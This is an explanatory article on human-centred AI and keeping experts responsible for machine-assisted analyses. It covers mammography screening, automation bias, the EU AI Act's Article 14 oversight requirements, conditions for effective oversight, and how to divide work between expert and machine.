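# Human-centred AI and human responsibility for complex analyses

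## What it means to keep a person responsible for an automated analysis

Human-centred AI is an approach to designing artificial intelligence around the people who use it and the people it affects, so that both groups retain understanding and control. It matters a good deal in work where experts once did the whole examination themselves and now review a machine's output. Radiologists read scans that software has already scored, forensic examiners compare fingerprints from a ranked list of candidates, and auditors and safety engineers investigate anomalies that an algorithm has flagged. Law and professional rules usually still hold the expert responsible for the result.

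These jobs are all analytical procedures, which are multi-step expert examinations of data whose results other people act on. Reading a screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, is a convenient example because its steps are easy to tell apart.

### One mammogram in five steps

1. Data collected. A radiographer positions the breast and takes the X-rays, usually two views of each side. She can repeat a blurred or badly placed view while the woman is still in the room. Nobody later in the chain can recover tissue that lay outside the frame.
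2. Machine analysis. Software computes a score for the likelihood of cancer and often marks the suspicious regions. No one normally intervenes in the individual case at this point. People made the choices that count months or years before: the provider, which developed the system (or had it developed) and markets it, chose the training data, and the deployer, the hospital or screening service that uses it, decided to buy it.
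3. Output displayed. The output is whatever the machine delivers to the expert: a label, a score, a ranked list, an explanation or a draft report. Somebody has set the threshold above which a region gets a mark, and somebody has decided whether the marks appear before or after the radiologist's own look.
4. Expert review. The reviewer is the qualified person who checks an output before anyone uses it. Here she is a radiologist, who looks at the images, the woman's earlier mammograms and her notes, and decides whether to recall her for more tests. She can disregard the output.
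5. Signed result. The radiologist puts her name to the report and the screening service writes to the woman. Changing the outcome now takes an amended report and a second letter, and if the first letter gave the all-clear, the reason to write again may not turn up until she has symptoms.

Services arrange the steps differently. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for example, the machine's score helped decide whether one radiologist or two read the images. But the person who signs always does so after several other people have made choices.

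The display is the easiest of these choices to overlook. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) gives an example from bone-marrow smears, where the share of plasma cells helps doctors diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A model may put a cell at 52% "plasma cell" and 48% "precursor B-cell". If the screen shows only the likelier label, the reviewer can't tell that the two were almost equally likely. She can still overrule the model, but she is missing the best reason to think she should.

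### Where the principle came from

Human-centred design predates the current interest in AI. The international standard ISO 9241-210 describes it, for interactive systems in general, as a process in which designers start from the users and their tasks, test designs with the users and revise. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman applied the idea to AI in a draft of February 2020, though *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) credits both his framework and a 2019 one by Xu.

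In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) argued against the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person limited time to veto the action, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human. A radiologist who approves machine-drafted reports works at about level 5. On a single scale like this, every increase in automation must reduce human control.

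Shneiderman replaced the single scale from human control to automation with two separate axes, so that a design can score high on both. Airbags and pacemakers belong where automation is high and human control is low, because nobody has time to intervene. Piano playing belongs where control is high and automation is low, because people want to master it for its own sake. For complex, poorly understood tasks in changing circumstances, he wanted high levels of both. He also saw dangers in too much of either. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX left its automatic flight-control system out of the user manual, and the airlines' pilots had no training in switching it off. With too much human control, people make deadly mistakes that a simple interlock would have prevented. Medical systems fall in his middle range of stakes, where a decision maker may have time to reflect or ask a colleague. His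 argument rests on examples, which allow for a reading room with high automation and high human control but don't show how common such rooms are.

Official bodies wrote the idea down as a principle in the same years. The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, wrote in 2019 that "AI systems should support human autonomy and decision-making" (quoted in *Human agency and oversight*, from the European research project PANELFIT). Human oversight means arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can correct, disregard or stop it. The summary in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) adds that proper oversight can have a human in the loop, on the loop or in command. Roughly, a radiologist who reads every mammogram is in the loop, a manager who watches the monthly recall rate is on the loop, and the service that can switch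 the software off is in command.

The World Health Organization (WHO) put the principle more strongly in its 2021 guidance, which the ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, republished: "humans should remain in full control of health-care systems and medical decisions" (the summary has only "in control"). WHO's experts wanted clinicians to be able to override the machine, and people to decide whether to use it for a particular decision. WHO's later guidance keeps the protection of human autonomy among its principles, according to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*. The EU's AI Act now requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, as the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out.

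### Three senses of "responsible"

"The radiologist is responsible" can mean that it is her job to read this morning's mammograms carefully. It can also mean that she has to answer for the result. If a missed cancer comes to light, the patient, the hospital and the professional regulator may ask her what she saw and why she decided as she did. Or it can mean that she is legally liable, so a court can make her pay compensation or impose another sanction.

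The task, the duty to explain and the liability often fall on different people. A trainee may have the task while her supervisor answers for it, and a radiologist may have to explain a miss for which the hospital pays. A manufacturer can be liable for defective software although none of its staff had the task of reading the patient's images. A rule that a radiologist must sign therefore settles who has the task and, in practice, who is asked to explain first, but it does not by itself settle who pays. In the ITU text, the WHO experts considered the division of liability between manufacturers and clinical users unsettled in the laws of most countries.

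They also thought that a hospital has a duty, beyond its legal liability, to take responsibility for the decisions of the algorithms it uses, even when nobody can explain in detail how an algorithm reached its result. They worried that when many people contribute to a system, none of them takes responsibility for it. One remedy they proposed is a no-fault model, which holds everyone who developed or deployed the system responsible, whatever they intended and however little they could control, rather than the single expert who is usually expected to sign off.

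### Why keep a person responsible at all

One reason is that the radiologist may have context the machine lacks. The machine receives the images and perhaps a few fields of data, while the radiologist may know that the woman felt a lump last week, or that an old operation explains the distortion on the left side. Gitau adds that two haematologists can disagree about a borderline cell without either being simply wrong, because they apply slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A model trained on one expert's labels learns that expert's version, so a high score against those labels shows agreement with one reading of the standard, which may not suit the patient. But how much context the machine lacks depends on what its provider gives it, so the argument is weaker for a system that also receives earlier mammograms and clinical notes.

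Keeping a person responsible can also help correct errors, because a second judge with different weaknesses can catch what the first one missed. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the machine, actually checks its work, and is willing to overrule it. People tend to take these conditions for granted. EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that deployers and the people whom a system affects may both assume that human operators will inevitably catch any anomaly. Reducing errors can also be a reason to let the machine decide. WHO's experts accepted in the ITU text that where compelling clinical evidence shows a machine doing a well-defined task better than people, leaving the decision to people can mean avoidable illness and death.

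The remaining reason is that somebody should answer to those who live with the result. A woman can ask a radiologist why she was not recalled and can press her on the reply. When a doctor and a machine disagree, as the WHO group observed, there is no reasoning with the algorithm to change its mind. (A system that converses can now produce reasons on request, but it still cannot lose a licence or owe anyone damages.)

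This last reason is the strongest of the three because it would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than any radiologist. But it requires a radiologist who understands enough about how the result was produced to give a real answer. Otherwise she becomes the scapegoat the WHO experts feared, blamed for faults she had no control over.

### How checking goes wrong

Researchers have names for the ways people misjudge automated systems. Two describe tendencies in the reviewer, and three describe what happens in a particular case.

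- Automation complacency is too little monitoring of an automated system because people assume that it works. After a year of sensible marks, the radiologist barely glances at the unmarked parts of the breast.
- Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The radiologist notices a high score and looks only for features that would justify it.
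- An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The software leaves a small cancer unmarked and the radiologist passes over it.
- A commission error is following a machine output that is wrong. The software marks a harmless calcium deposit as suspicious, and the radiologist recalls a healthy woman for a biopsy.
- Under-reliance is rejecting or discounting an output that is right. The software marks a faint distortion that is in fact a tumour, and the radiologist dismisses it as one more false alarm.

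Gitau uses "automation bias" for over-reliance in general, including the reduced scrutiny that other writers call complacency. Complacency is worth distinguishing because it can go unnoticed for a long time. A complacent radiologist who reads the mammograms of two hundred healthy women makes no omission errors, since there is nothing to miss. Under-reliance also belongs on the list of faults, because the obvious remedy for the others is to tell reviewers to be suspicious, and a reviewer who distrusts everything discards the machine's correct findings along with its mistakes.

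### Two tests of successful oversight

Whether oversight works depends on what one compares it with. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) suggests that oversight may count as successful if person and machine together do better than the machine alone, or if together they do no worse than the person alone. Invented figures for the share of mammograms judged correctly at two clinics show how much the results can differ under these two criteria.

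| | Radiologist alone | Machine alone | Together | Beats the machine alone? | No worse than the radiologist alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 80% | 90% | 85% | No | Yes |
| Clinic B | 80% | 60% | 70% | Yes | No |

At clinic A, the radiologist does better work with the software than without it, but patients would have done better still if she had left its output unchanged. At clinic B, the software is poor, and although the radiologist corrects some of its errors, she would do best to switch it off.

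Schlicker and colleagues asked 48 physicians, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI recommendation. The researchers set the recommendations to be right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and 0% in the next three blocks. In the first block, the physicians classified about 81% of the recordings correctly, which was worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks they did better than the AI, but worse than physicians had done on the same recordings before seeing its recommendations. They got 58% right in the last block, where every recommendation was wrong. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

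This was a laboratory task with no patient to examine, and the collapse was far steeper than most clinics will see. Because the researchers controlled the error rate, the findings concern the physicians, not the quality of any particular product. They do show that each criterion can be too easy to meet. Almost anyone can meet one by outperforming a machine that has failed, and a radiologist whose machine is better than she is can meet the other by signing its output unread.

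The right comparison therefore depends on what a screening service would realistically do otherwise. If it would let the software decide alone, adding a reviewer is justified only if she improves on the software's decisions. If it would have radiologists read unaided, the software must at least not make their readings worse. A service can't make this second comparison if its radiologists always see the software's output first, because it never measures how well they read unaided.

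A single percentage can mislead in either comparison when the disease is rare. If 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, a machine that calls every mammogram clear is right 99.4% of the time but finds none of the cancers. Gitau describes the same problem with bone-marrow smears, where plasma cells may be as few as 1% of the cells at first assessment and a model can score well while missing most of them. Both comparisons therefore have to be made twice for screening, once for the cancers found and once for the healthy women recalled, because an arrangement can pass one test and fail the other.

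## What human-centred design requires of an analytical system

### Control and automation in a pain pump

A radiologist can properly answer for a result only if her workstation lets her understand and change it. Shneiderman's two axes, human control and automation, offer one way to compare designs on this point. His most detailed example is devices that give patients pain medicine after surgery.

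A bag that drips a fixed amount of morphine has little automation and gives the patient little control. A machine that sets the dose from body sensors and the time of day is more automated but still leaves him little control, and its sensors can't measure how much pain he feels. A trigger that he squeezes for another dose gives him control with little automation. Since he could overdose, the designers add a lockout, typically six to ten minutes between doses, and a limit on the total over one to four hours. Shneiderman proposed a pump with both high automation and high human control, which would keep the trigger but use machine learning to choose suitable doses. It would also show the patient why his medicine is limited, and a hospital control centre would monitor hundreds of these pumps.

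Both can be high in that pump because the patient and the software handle different parts of the work. The patient recognises the pain, and the software calculates a safe dose. A phone camera similarly sets the aperture and focus while the photographer chooses the picture, and she can touch the screen to move the focus if it is on a nearby bush instead of her friend. In a reading room, software could measure every calcium deposit and line up the earlier mammograms while the radiologist decides whether to recall the woman.

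Control and automation do trade off when either the person or the machine, but not both, can make a decision. Even with Shneiderman's best pump, a patient who wants another dose during the lockout can't have it, because the lockout exists to take that choice away from the patient. Shneiderman partly conceded this, writing that high levels of both are the goal "often, but not always", and that tasks can pass to the computer as their conditions become standardised. He also left two difficulties unresolved. People lose skills they may need when the automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act.

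Faster work can reduce human control in a less visible way, by leaving less time to check each case. Suppose new software lets a service send a radiologist 100 mammograms an hour instead of 50. Her override button still works, but she has 36 seconds for each case instead of 72. She therefore has less control in practice, unless the service uses some of the saved time for checking. Shneiderman had no way to measure this difference, and he named objective measures of control and autonomy as a task for future research. His framework is therefore better as a guide to what designers should attempt than as evidence that a particular workstation succeeds.

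His design principles are easier to apply. They include keeping the objects of interest on display, making actions quick and reversible, and giving feedback after each one. For the radiologist, this means the images stay beside the score, she can undo a change, and the screen confirms when her change has reached the report.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a way that lets the people overseeing them do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 doesn't prescribe particular screens or buttons, apart from a stop button or something similar, so what each ability means for a mammography workstation is open to interpretation.

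The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. A radiologist would need to know which groups of women and which X-ray machines the provider tested the software on, and how many cancers it missed. She would also need a warning when an image is unlike those in the tests. Single cases rarely reveal a gradual decline in the software's performance, so it would help to chart each month how often radiologists disagreed with the software and how many of the recalled women turned out to have cancer.

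They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A permanent on-screen warning is the easiest response but probably the weakest, because people stop reading a message that never changes. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, suggests in a non-binding guide that providers include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs. In its example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one. The deployer then studies the responses to see who trusts the system too much. AESIA would allow the mode only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one.

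The third ability is interpreting the output correctly, and even a single number can be misread. A score of 70 might mean a 70% chance of cancer, or it might mean that 70% of mammograms look less suspicious. In the second case, 300 of every 1,000 women would have mammograms at least this suspicious. If 6 of the 1,000 have cancer, then even if all 6 are among those 300, only 2% of the 300 have it. The workstation should therefore show what the number means and where the threshold for a mark lies. AESIA recommends giving general information before details, adapting the language to the reader, and using counterfactuals, which describe what would have changed the output. Only experiments can show whether such explanations help reviewers catch errors.

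Article 14 also requires that people can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output. Disregarding, overriding and reversing require different functions. A radiologist disregards a mark by passing over it and overrides a recommendation by changing "recall" to "no recall". To reverse a decision, she has to undo something that has already taken effect, such as an appointment the booking system has made. Reversal is the hardest to build because it involves software that the provider of the reading system may not control.

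Overriding the system also has to be about as easy as accepting its output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that people who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they think they couldn't explain their objection well. The service still needs records to learn from. AESIA advises logging both the system's proposal and the person's final action, which software can do without asking the person anything. If the service also wants reasons, it could ask for them after a sample of acceptances as well as overrides, so that accepting is not always quicker.

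The last ability is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it in a safe state. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still, but a safe state is harder to define for software that reads scans. If someone stops the software halfway through sorting the morning's mammograms by urgency, some urgent cases may sit unmarked at the bottom of the queue. The workstation should then show which cases the software has not read and put them in a sensible order. AESIA adds that there should be a continuity plan so that the work can resume. Someone must also have the authority to stop the software, and a radiologist who can disregard it for one woman may not have the authority to switch it off for the whole service.

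### Two people for remote biometric identification

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer helps much more when the two work separately. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms one false match in ten. Both will confirm only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if the second reviewer simply follows the first. Real pairs will usually fall somewhere in between, because two people who look at the same blurred face tend to make the same mistake. A workstation can at least hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded hers.

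The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception does not affect the five abilities. In these fields, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check for some of the people who most need it.

### When the rules apply, and the state of the standards

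Parliament and Council changed the timetable in 2026 with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July. According to the National Law Review, it moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment, education, credit and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products. A summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, confirms the postponement to 2027 and 2028. Mammography software, as a medical device, would normally come under the later date. The European Commission's text marks no amendment to Article 14, so providers have more time to meet the same requirements.

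They also need the time because the technical standards are unfinished. A provider that follows a recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the law, although Sterz and colleagues note that in a dispute a court would still have to examine whether the oversight was effective. DIN, the German standards body, issued the relevant draft on human oversight, EN 18229-3, in English on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and as not specific to any sector. Hospitals and police laboratories will therefore have to work out the details for themselves.

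Its table of contents goes further than Article 14 in some places. It has separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it, and for disregard, override, reverse and the transition to a safe state. Other headings cover the time a person has to react, cases in which nobody could intervene in real time, and ways to keep the reviewers of biometric matches independent of each other. As late as December 2025, AESIA was referring providers to a draft of Part 1 whose title combined logging, transparency and human oversight. Human oversight now has its own part, but that part is still a draft and can't yet support the presumption of conformity.

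An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, is also in development. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national standards bodies can still ask for changes.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 lists abilities without defining the "effective" oversight they should produce. Sterz and colleagues proposed a definition based on the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly reducing risk. They argue that a person is effective at oversight if and only if she meets four conditions.

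- Causal power. She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option, and so does a workplace that ignores her objections by default. An option that is real but unattractive, such as halting a whole production line, still counts.
- Epistemic access. She knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what would follow if she stepped in. She needn't know everything.
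- Self-control. She can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Someone who has not slept lacks this, and so may a person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and they deliberately leave open how much of each is enough, because the answer differs between a university admissions tool and a factory robot.

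The conditions help to find gaps in a design. For example, an auditor might use software that classifies payments as proper or improper. Her screen shows the verdict, a risk score of 87 and a working override button, but she has no access to the invoices or the ledger. She has causal power, and she may also be well rested and keen to find fraud, but she has no basis for deciding when to press the button.

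Suppose the software judges 100 payments and gets 90 right. If the auditor overrides ten verdicts on hunches no better than chance, she will on average spoil nine correct ones and fix one mistake, which leaves 82 right. She would do better never to override a verdict, but then the firm gains nothing by letting her do so. A written explanation helps only a little. If the explanation is that the supplier is new and the amount is just below the approval limit, she can judge whether these are good grounds for suspicion, but she needs the invoice, preferably one click away, to check that they are true.

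A provider working through the five abilities listed in Article 14 could overlook the overseer's need to see the invoices. Sterz and colleagues match the abilities to override and stop the system with causal power and self-control, and the abilities to understand the system and interpret its output with epistemic access. But they observe that the list never mentions the system's input. Even so, a court might well find that oversight without the invoices is not "effective".

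Almost nothing in the article corresponds to fitting intentions, since the law regulates what people do and rarely what they want. Yet design and management can affect intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who must guard against unfair treatment and invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable, the two duties conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which drew on workshops where participants helped design oversight interfaces, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely, although no interface will stop a reviewer who intends harm.

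The conditions can also affect one another. In the study *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a system and a drone crashed. Participants without a meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. These findings describe participants' feelings rather than how well they supervised the system, but they suggest that designers who take away a reviewer's real choices may also weaken her sense that she understands the case.

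A weakness of the definition is that whenever oversight fails, someone can say afterwards that one of the conditions must have been missing. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues could listen to every recording and reject every recommendation, and they still followed bad advice. One can reply that they lacked epistemic access because they didn't notice how unreliable the advice had become, but inspecting the equipment wouldn't have revealed this. The four conditions are good for finding faults before a system goes into use, such as the auditor's missing invoices, but they can't show that a system without obvious faults will work.

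### Why a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce

Awareness of automation bias is the ability most vulnerable to this problem because it is a state of mind. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined what would happen if an authority tried to enforce this awareness.

Article 14 of the AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, who controls the interface and the instructions. But the bias arises in the deployer's workplace, where workload, fatigue and training all affect it. For example, a provider can write an excellent warning for a radiologist, but her hospital may then double her caseload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty where they control the causes, and they think this is a plausible reading of the Act's separate rules for deployers.

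They also expect some providers to assume that they can meet the duty simply by including a paragraph in the manual to inform the reviewer that automation bias exists. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, so it should matter whether the measures make anyone more aware of the bias. But an authority would then need evidence of this effect, which raises further difficulties.

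One bad decision seldom proves automation bias. If a radiologist agrees with the software and misses a cancer, she may have trusted it too much, or she may have looked carefully and made the same mistake on her own. To tell these apart, investigators would need many decisions, ideally from an experiment that compares reviewers' decisions with and without the software's output. Laux and Ruschemeier think re-enacting a real oversight process in this way would usually cost too much.

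Investigators must also know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from hiring, in which a provider treats a selection as fair if each group's rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But with numbers this small, selecting one more woman would remove the gap, and the employer may conclude that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law doesn't set a fixed percentage that would settle the question. Investigators can't show that a reviewer was wrong to accept an output if there is no agreement that the output was wrong.

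This second difficulty is much smaller in some analytical procedures than in others. A biopsy, or a cancer diagnosed a year later, will often show whether a mammogram was read correctly, and an auditor can sometimes trace a payment to its destination. When the correct answer eventually becomes known, a deployer can count how often its reviewers accepted wrong outputs and rejected right ones. The argument is strongest for judgements of fairness and for legal decisions, which have no such outside standard.

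For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses. A psychologist could examine what the reviewers had been told about automation bias and look at the time stamps on their decisions. If a reviewer signed forty complicated reports ten seconds apart, the witness could say that she could not have checked them, without knowing her state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier also want the coming standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement can change as the evidence does. They would have the standards cover other biases too, since a provider that fears only over-reliance has a reason to make reviewers too suspicious.

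Somebody has to test whether a system complies before any case reaches court. Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods, with checklists at one end and empirical trials at the other. A checklist covers items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the reviewer about her tendency to over-trust the system. It is cheap, and an auditor can complete it without watching anybody work. In an empirical trial, reviewers oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and correct them properly. Trials need specialist staff, their results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how soon to repeat them after an update or a change of personnel. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for instance by holding a trial when the checklist is inconclusive.

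It would be better to choose between inspection and trials according to the kind of requirement. An auditor can test a stop button by pressing it, and a trial with forty radiologists would add little. A tick beside "the reviewer is aware of automation bias" shows only that a training session took place, so checking that item requires watching what reviewers do with wrong outputs. Such trials are expensive partly because errors are rare. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer has to read about 500 ordinary cases to meet ten mistakes. The draft European standard has a heading on testing for automation bias, which suggests that its drafters think a warning is not enough, but the standard would have to specify the test fairly precisely. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, and that in hindsight a deployer can defend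 whatever it did as the best option available.

### Finding out what investigators need

Somebody has to ask the people who do the work what should be on the screen from day to day, because neither the law nor a list of conditions can specify it. In *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues (2025) show how to consult users under awkward conditions. They were helping to build software for a British law-enforcement agency whose investigators sort through large volumes of potentially distressing criminal material.

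Twelve investigators from three teams took part, most of them in interviews of up to an hour and a half. The agency did not allow recordings, so one interviewer asked questions while another took notes. Two researchers, one in software engineering and one in forensic psychology, then separately listed the requirements they found in the notes, and a third settled disagreements. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the first two researchers scored between 0.42 and 0.52 for the first three sets of notes. After they had worked out a common vocabulary, they scored between 0.62 and 0.86 for the rest. Once duplicates and anything outside the project's agreed scope were removed, 827 requirements remained.

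In interviews, some investigators wanted a summary report to explain what the software had found. The researchers filed this request under the theme "tool's output" and the sub-theme "explainability", and the resulting design attaches an explanation to each prediction. Investigators also wanted the software to indicate when its results were uncertain. They would accept a slower system if it was more accurate, and two sets of notes listed ease of use as the key quality.

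Several of their requests correspond to Article 14. They wanted to validate the output, to be able to make decisions by hand, and to have someone check every month or every year that the system was still working properly. One participant also raised a need that the five abilities leave out. This participant expected the software to lose some of the context in the incoming data, so a person would have to assess the data directly. The auditor in the earlier example could not see this input, and the participant recognised the need to see it without relying on any theory of oversight.

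Interviews also reveal conflicting wishes. The investigators hoped that software would spare them some of the distressing material, but they insisted that a person check its results, which may mean looking at the same material. One investigator complained about an earlier tool's false alarms. The new design uses several models for the same type of activity to avoid missing anything, but if an alarm from any one of them is enough, the investigators will get more false alarms. Designers can't settle such conflicts by counting requests, because the agency has to decide how many missed crimes it would accept to spare its staff a given amount of distress and wasted work.

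Nowack and colleagues conclude that full automation is very unlikely in this field because crime and official guidance keep changing. Their participants clearly believed this, but twelve people in one agency, working on one type of crime, can't establish what future software will be able to do. They are more reliable about their own work, but even there they have yet to demonstrate that they notice the software's mistakes. The design depends on this because it uses their corrections to retrain the models, which will improve the software only if they catch its errors. Any wrong output they approve could go back into the training data as a correct answer.

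## Dividing the work between the expert and the machine

The investigators whom Nowack and colleagues interviewed wanted software to sort their material and people to check the results. Psychologists had suggested a similar division of work much earlier, for air traffic control. Ten of them wrote *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) for the body planning America's future system. The report included a list of what people and machines each do better.

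They thought people were better than the machines of the day at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. They thought machines were better at responding fast and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and doing other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once.

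Taken literally, the list gives each task to whichever does it better, the person or the machine. In 1951, reading a mammogram would have gone to people, because it needs pattern perception and judgement. Software now does some of that work, and the psychologists had warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, de Winter and Dodou (2011) noted that machines could already learn from data and, in some circumstances, recognise faces better than people. They still defended the list as a good approximation of what gets automated. Critics they cite object that it ignores tasks that both people and machines do well, or that neither does well, and that a new machine changes the expert's job instead of simply removing part of it. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a "trap" by making a list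 at all.

The report's advice about monitoring has held up better. Fitts and colleagues thought that people watch machines badly during long quiet periods, and they proposed that machines should generally monitor people instead. For example, they wanted equipment to stop an air traffic controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. A radiologist who spends her day approving a machine's reports has the kind of job they advised against.

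### Different degrees of automation at each stage

Reading a mammogram is too large a task to assign entirely to either the expert or the machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided such work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. Each stage can be automated to a different degree.

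In one screening service, a radiographer might position the breast by hand, software might score every image, a radiologist might decide which patients to recall, and the booking system might send the letter as soon as she signs. Automation is then low for gathering information and deciding, but high for analysis and action. Another service could let the same software clear the lowest-scoring mammograms without a radiologist, which would raise automation only at the deciding stage. In a fingerprint laboratory, software may search millions of stored prints for candidates, while the examiner does the detailed comparison.

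Asking which stage a new product automates is therefore more useful than asking how automated the whole procedure is. But automation at one stage affects the next. If the workstation displays only the regions the software has marked, the radiologist formally makes the whole decision, but on evidence the software selected.

Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to judge each proposed degree of automation mainly by its effect on people's workload, understanding of the situation, complacency and skills. Their model is good for describing a design and reminding designers what to check, but it may be much worse at predicting results. Jamieson and Skraaning, who had spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of industrial process control, wrote that models of this kind had been of little use in predicting how well people performed in that setting.

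### Four ways to share the reading

Most services use one of a few arrangements or a combination of them. Suppose a service screens 10,000 women. Without software, two radiologists read every mammogram, for a total of 20,000 readings.

- Machine as adviser. Both radiologists still read every mammogram, now with the software's score and marks on the screen. They see everything, but they never see it without the machine's opinion. The number of readings stays at 20,000.
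- Machine as second reader. One radiologist reads each mammogram and records her decision before any output appears. The software reads it separately, and another radiologist settles the disagreements. The first radiologist sees every case with no hint from the machine. If there are 500 disagreements, the total is 10,500 readings.
- Machine as sorter. The score determines which mammograms come first, or how many people read each one. A radiologist sees every case, but she may be the only one who does, and she can often guess the machine's opinion from the queue she is working through. If 10% of the mammograms go to two radiologists and the rest to one, there are 11,000 readings.
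- Machine alone on selected cases. The software clears the mammograms it is surest about and two radiologists read each of the others. They see nothing of the cleared cases, so they can't correct mistakes there, and they may lose some of their feel for ordinary mammograms. If the software clears half, 10,000 readings remain.

On these figures, the last three arrangements save nearly the same amount of work but allow different errors. With the machine as second reader, a cancer goes undetected if both the radiologist and the software miss it. With the machine as sorter, a cancer may go undetected because the software gave it a low score and the only radiologist who looked expected a healthy breast. With the machine working alone, a cancer goes undetected if the software misses it. Using the machine as second reader comes closest to what Fitts and colleagues recommended, since the machine checks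 the person. It also keeps a record of how well the radiologist reads unaided.

A machine working alone can save many more readings than one working alongside a radiologist. If a radiologist must look at every mammogram, a service that starts from double reading can save at most half its readings. A machine that clears 80% of the cases alone would leave only 4,000 of the 20,000.

### When to leave a case to the machine

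On cost alone, a service should leave a case to the machine when the machine's mistakes cost less than the expert's mistakes and her time together. Let *m* be the machine's error rate on cases of this kind, *h* the expert's error rate, *C* the cost of an error and *t* the cost of the expert's time. The machine costs *mC* per case on average, and the expert costs *hC* + *t*. The machine should therefore have the case if

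*mC* < *hC* + *t*, which is the same as *m* < *h* + *t*/*C*.

Suppose an error costs 1,000, the expert's time costs 5 per case, and she is wrong in 3% of cases. Her errors cost 30 per case on average, and her time brings the total to 35. A machine that is wrong in 3.5% of cases also costs 35 per case, so the machine costs less than the expert only if its error rate is below 3.5%.

Under this rule, the machine can be slightly worse than the expert and still get the work. With an error rate of 3.2%, it makes 320 mistakes in 10,000 cases, while the expert makes 300. The 20 extra mistakes cost 20,000, but the service saves 50,000 in expert time. The allowance shrinks as mistakes become more expensive. The highest error rate at which the machine still gets the work is 3.05% if an error costs 10,000, and 8% if it costs 100.

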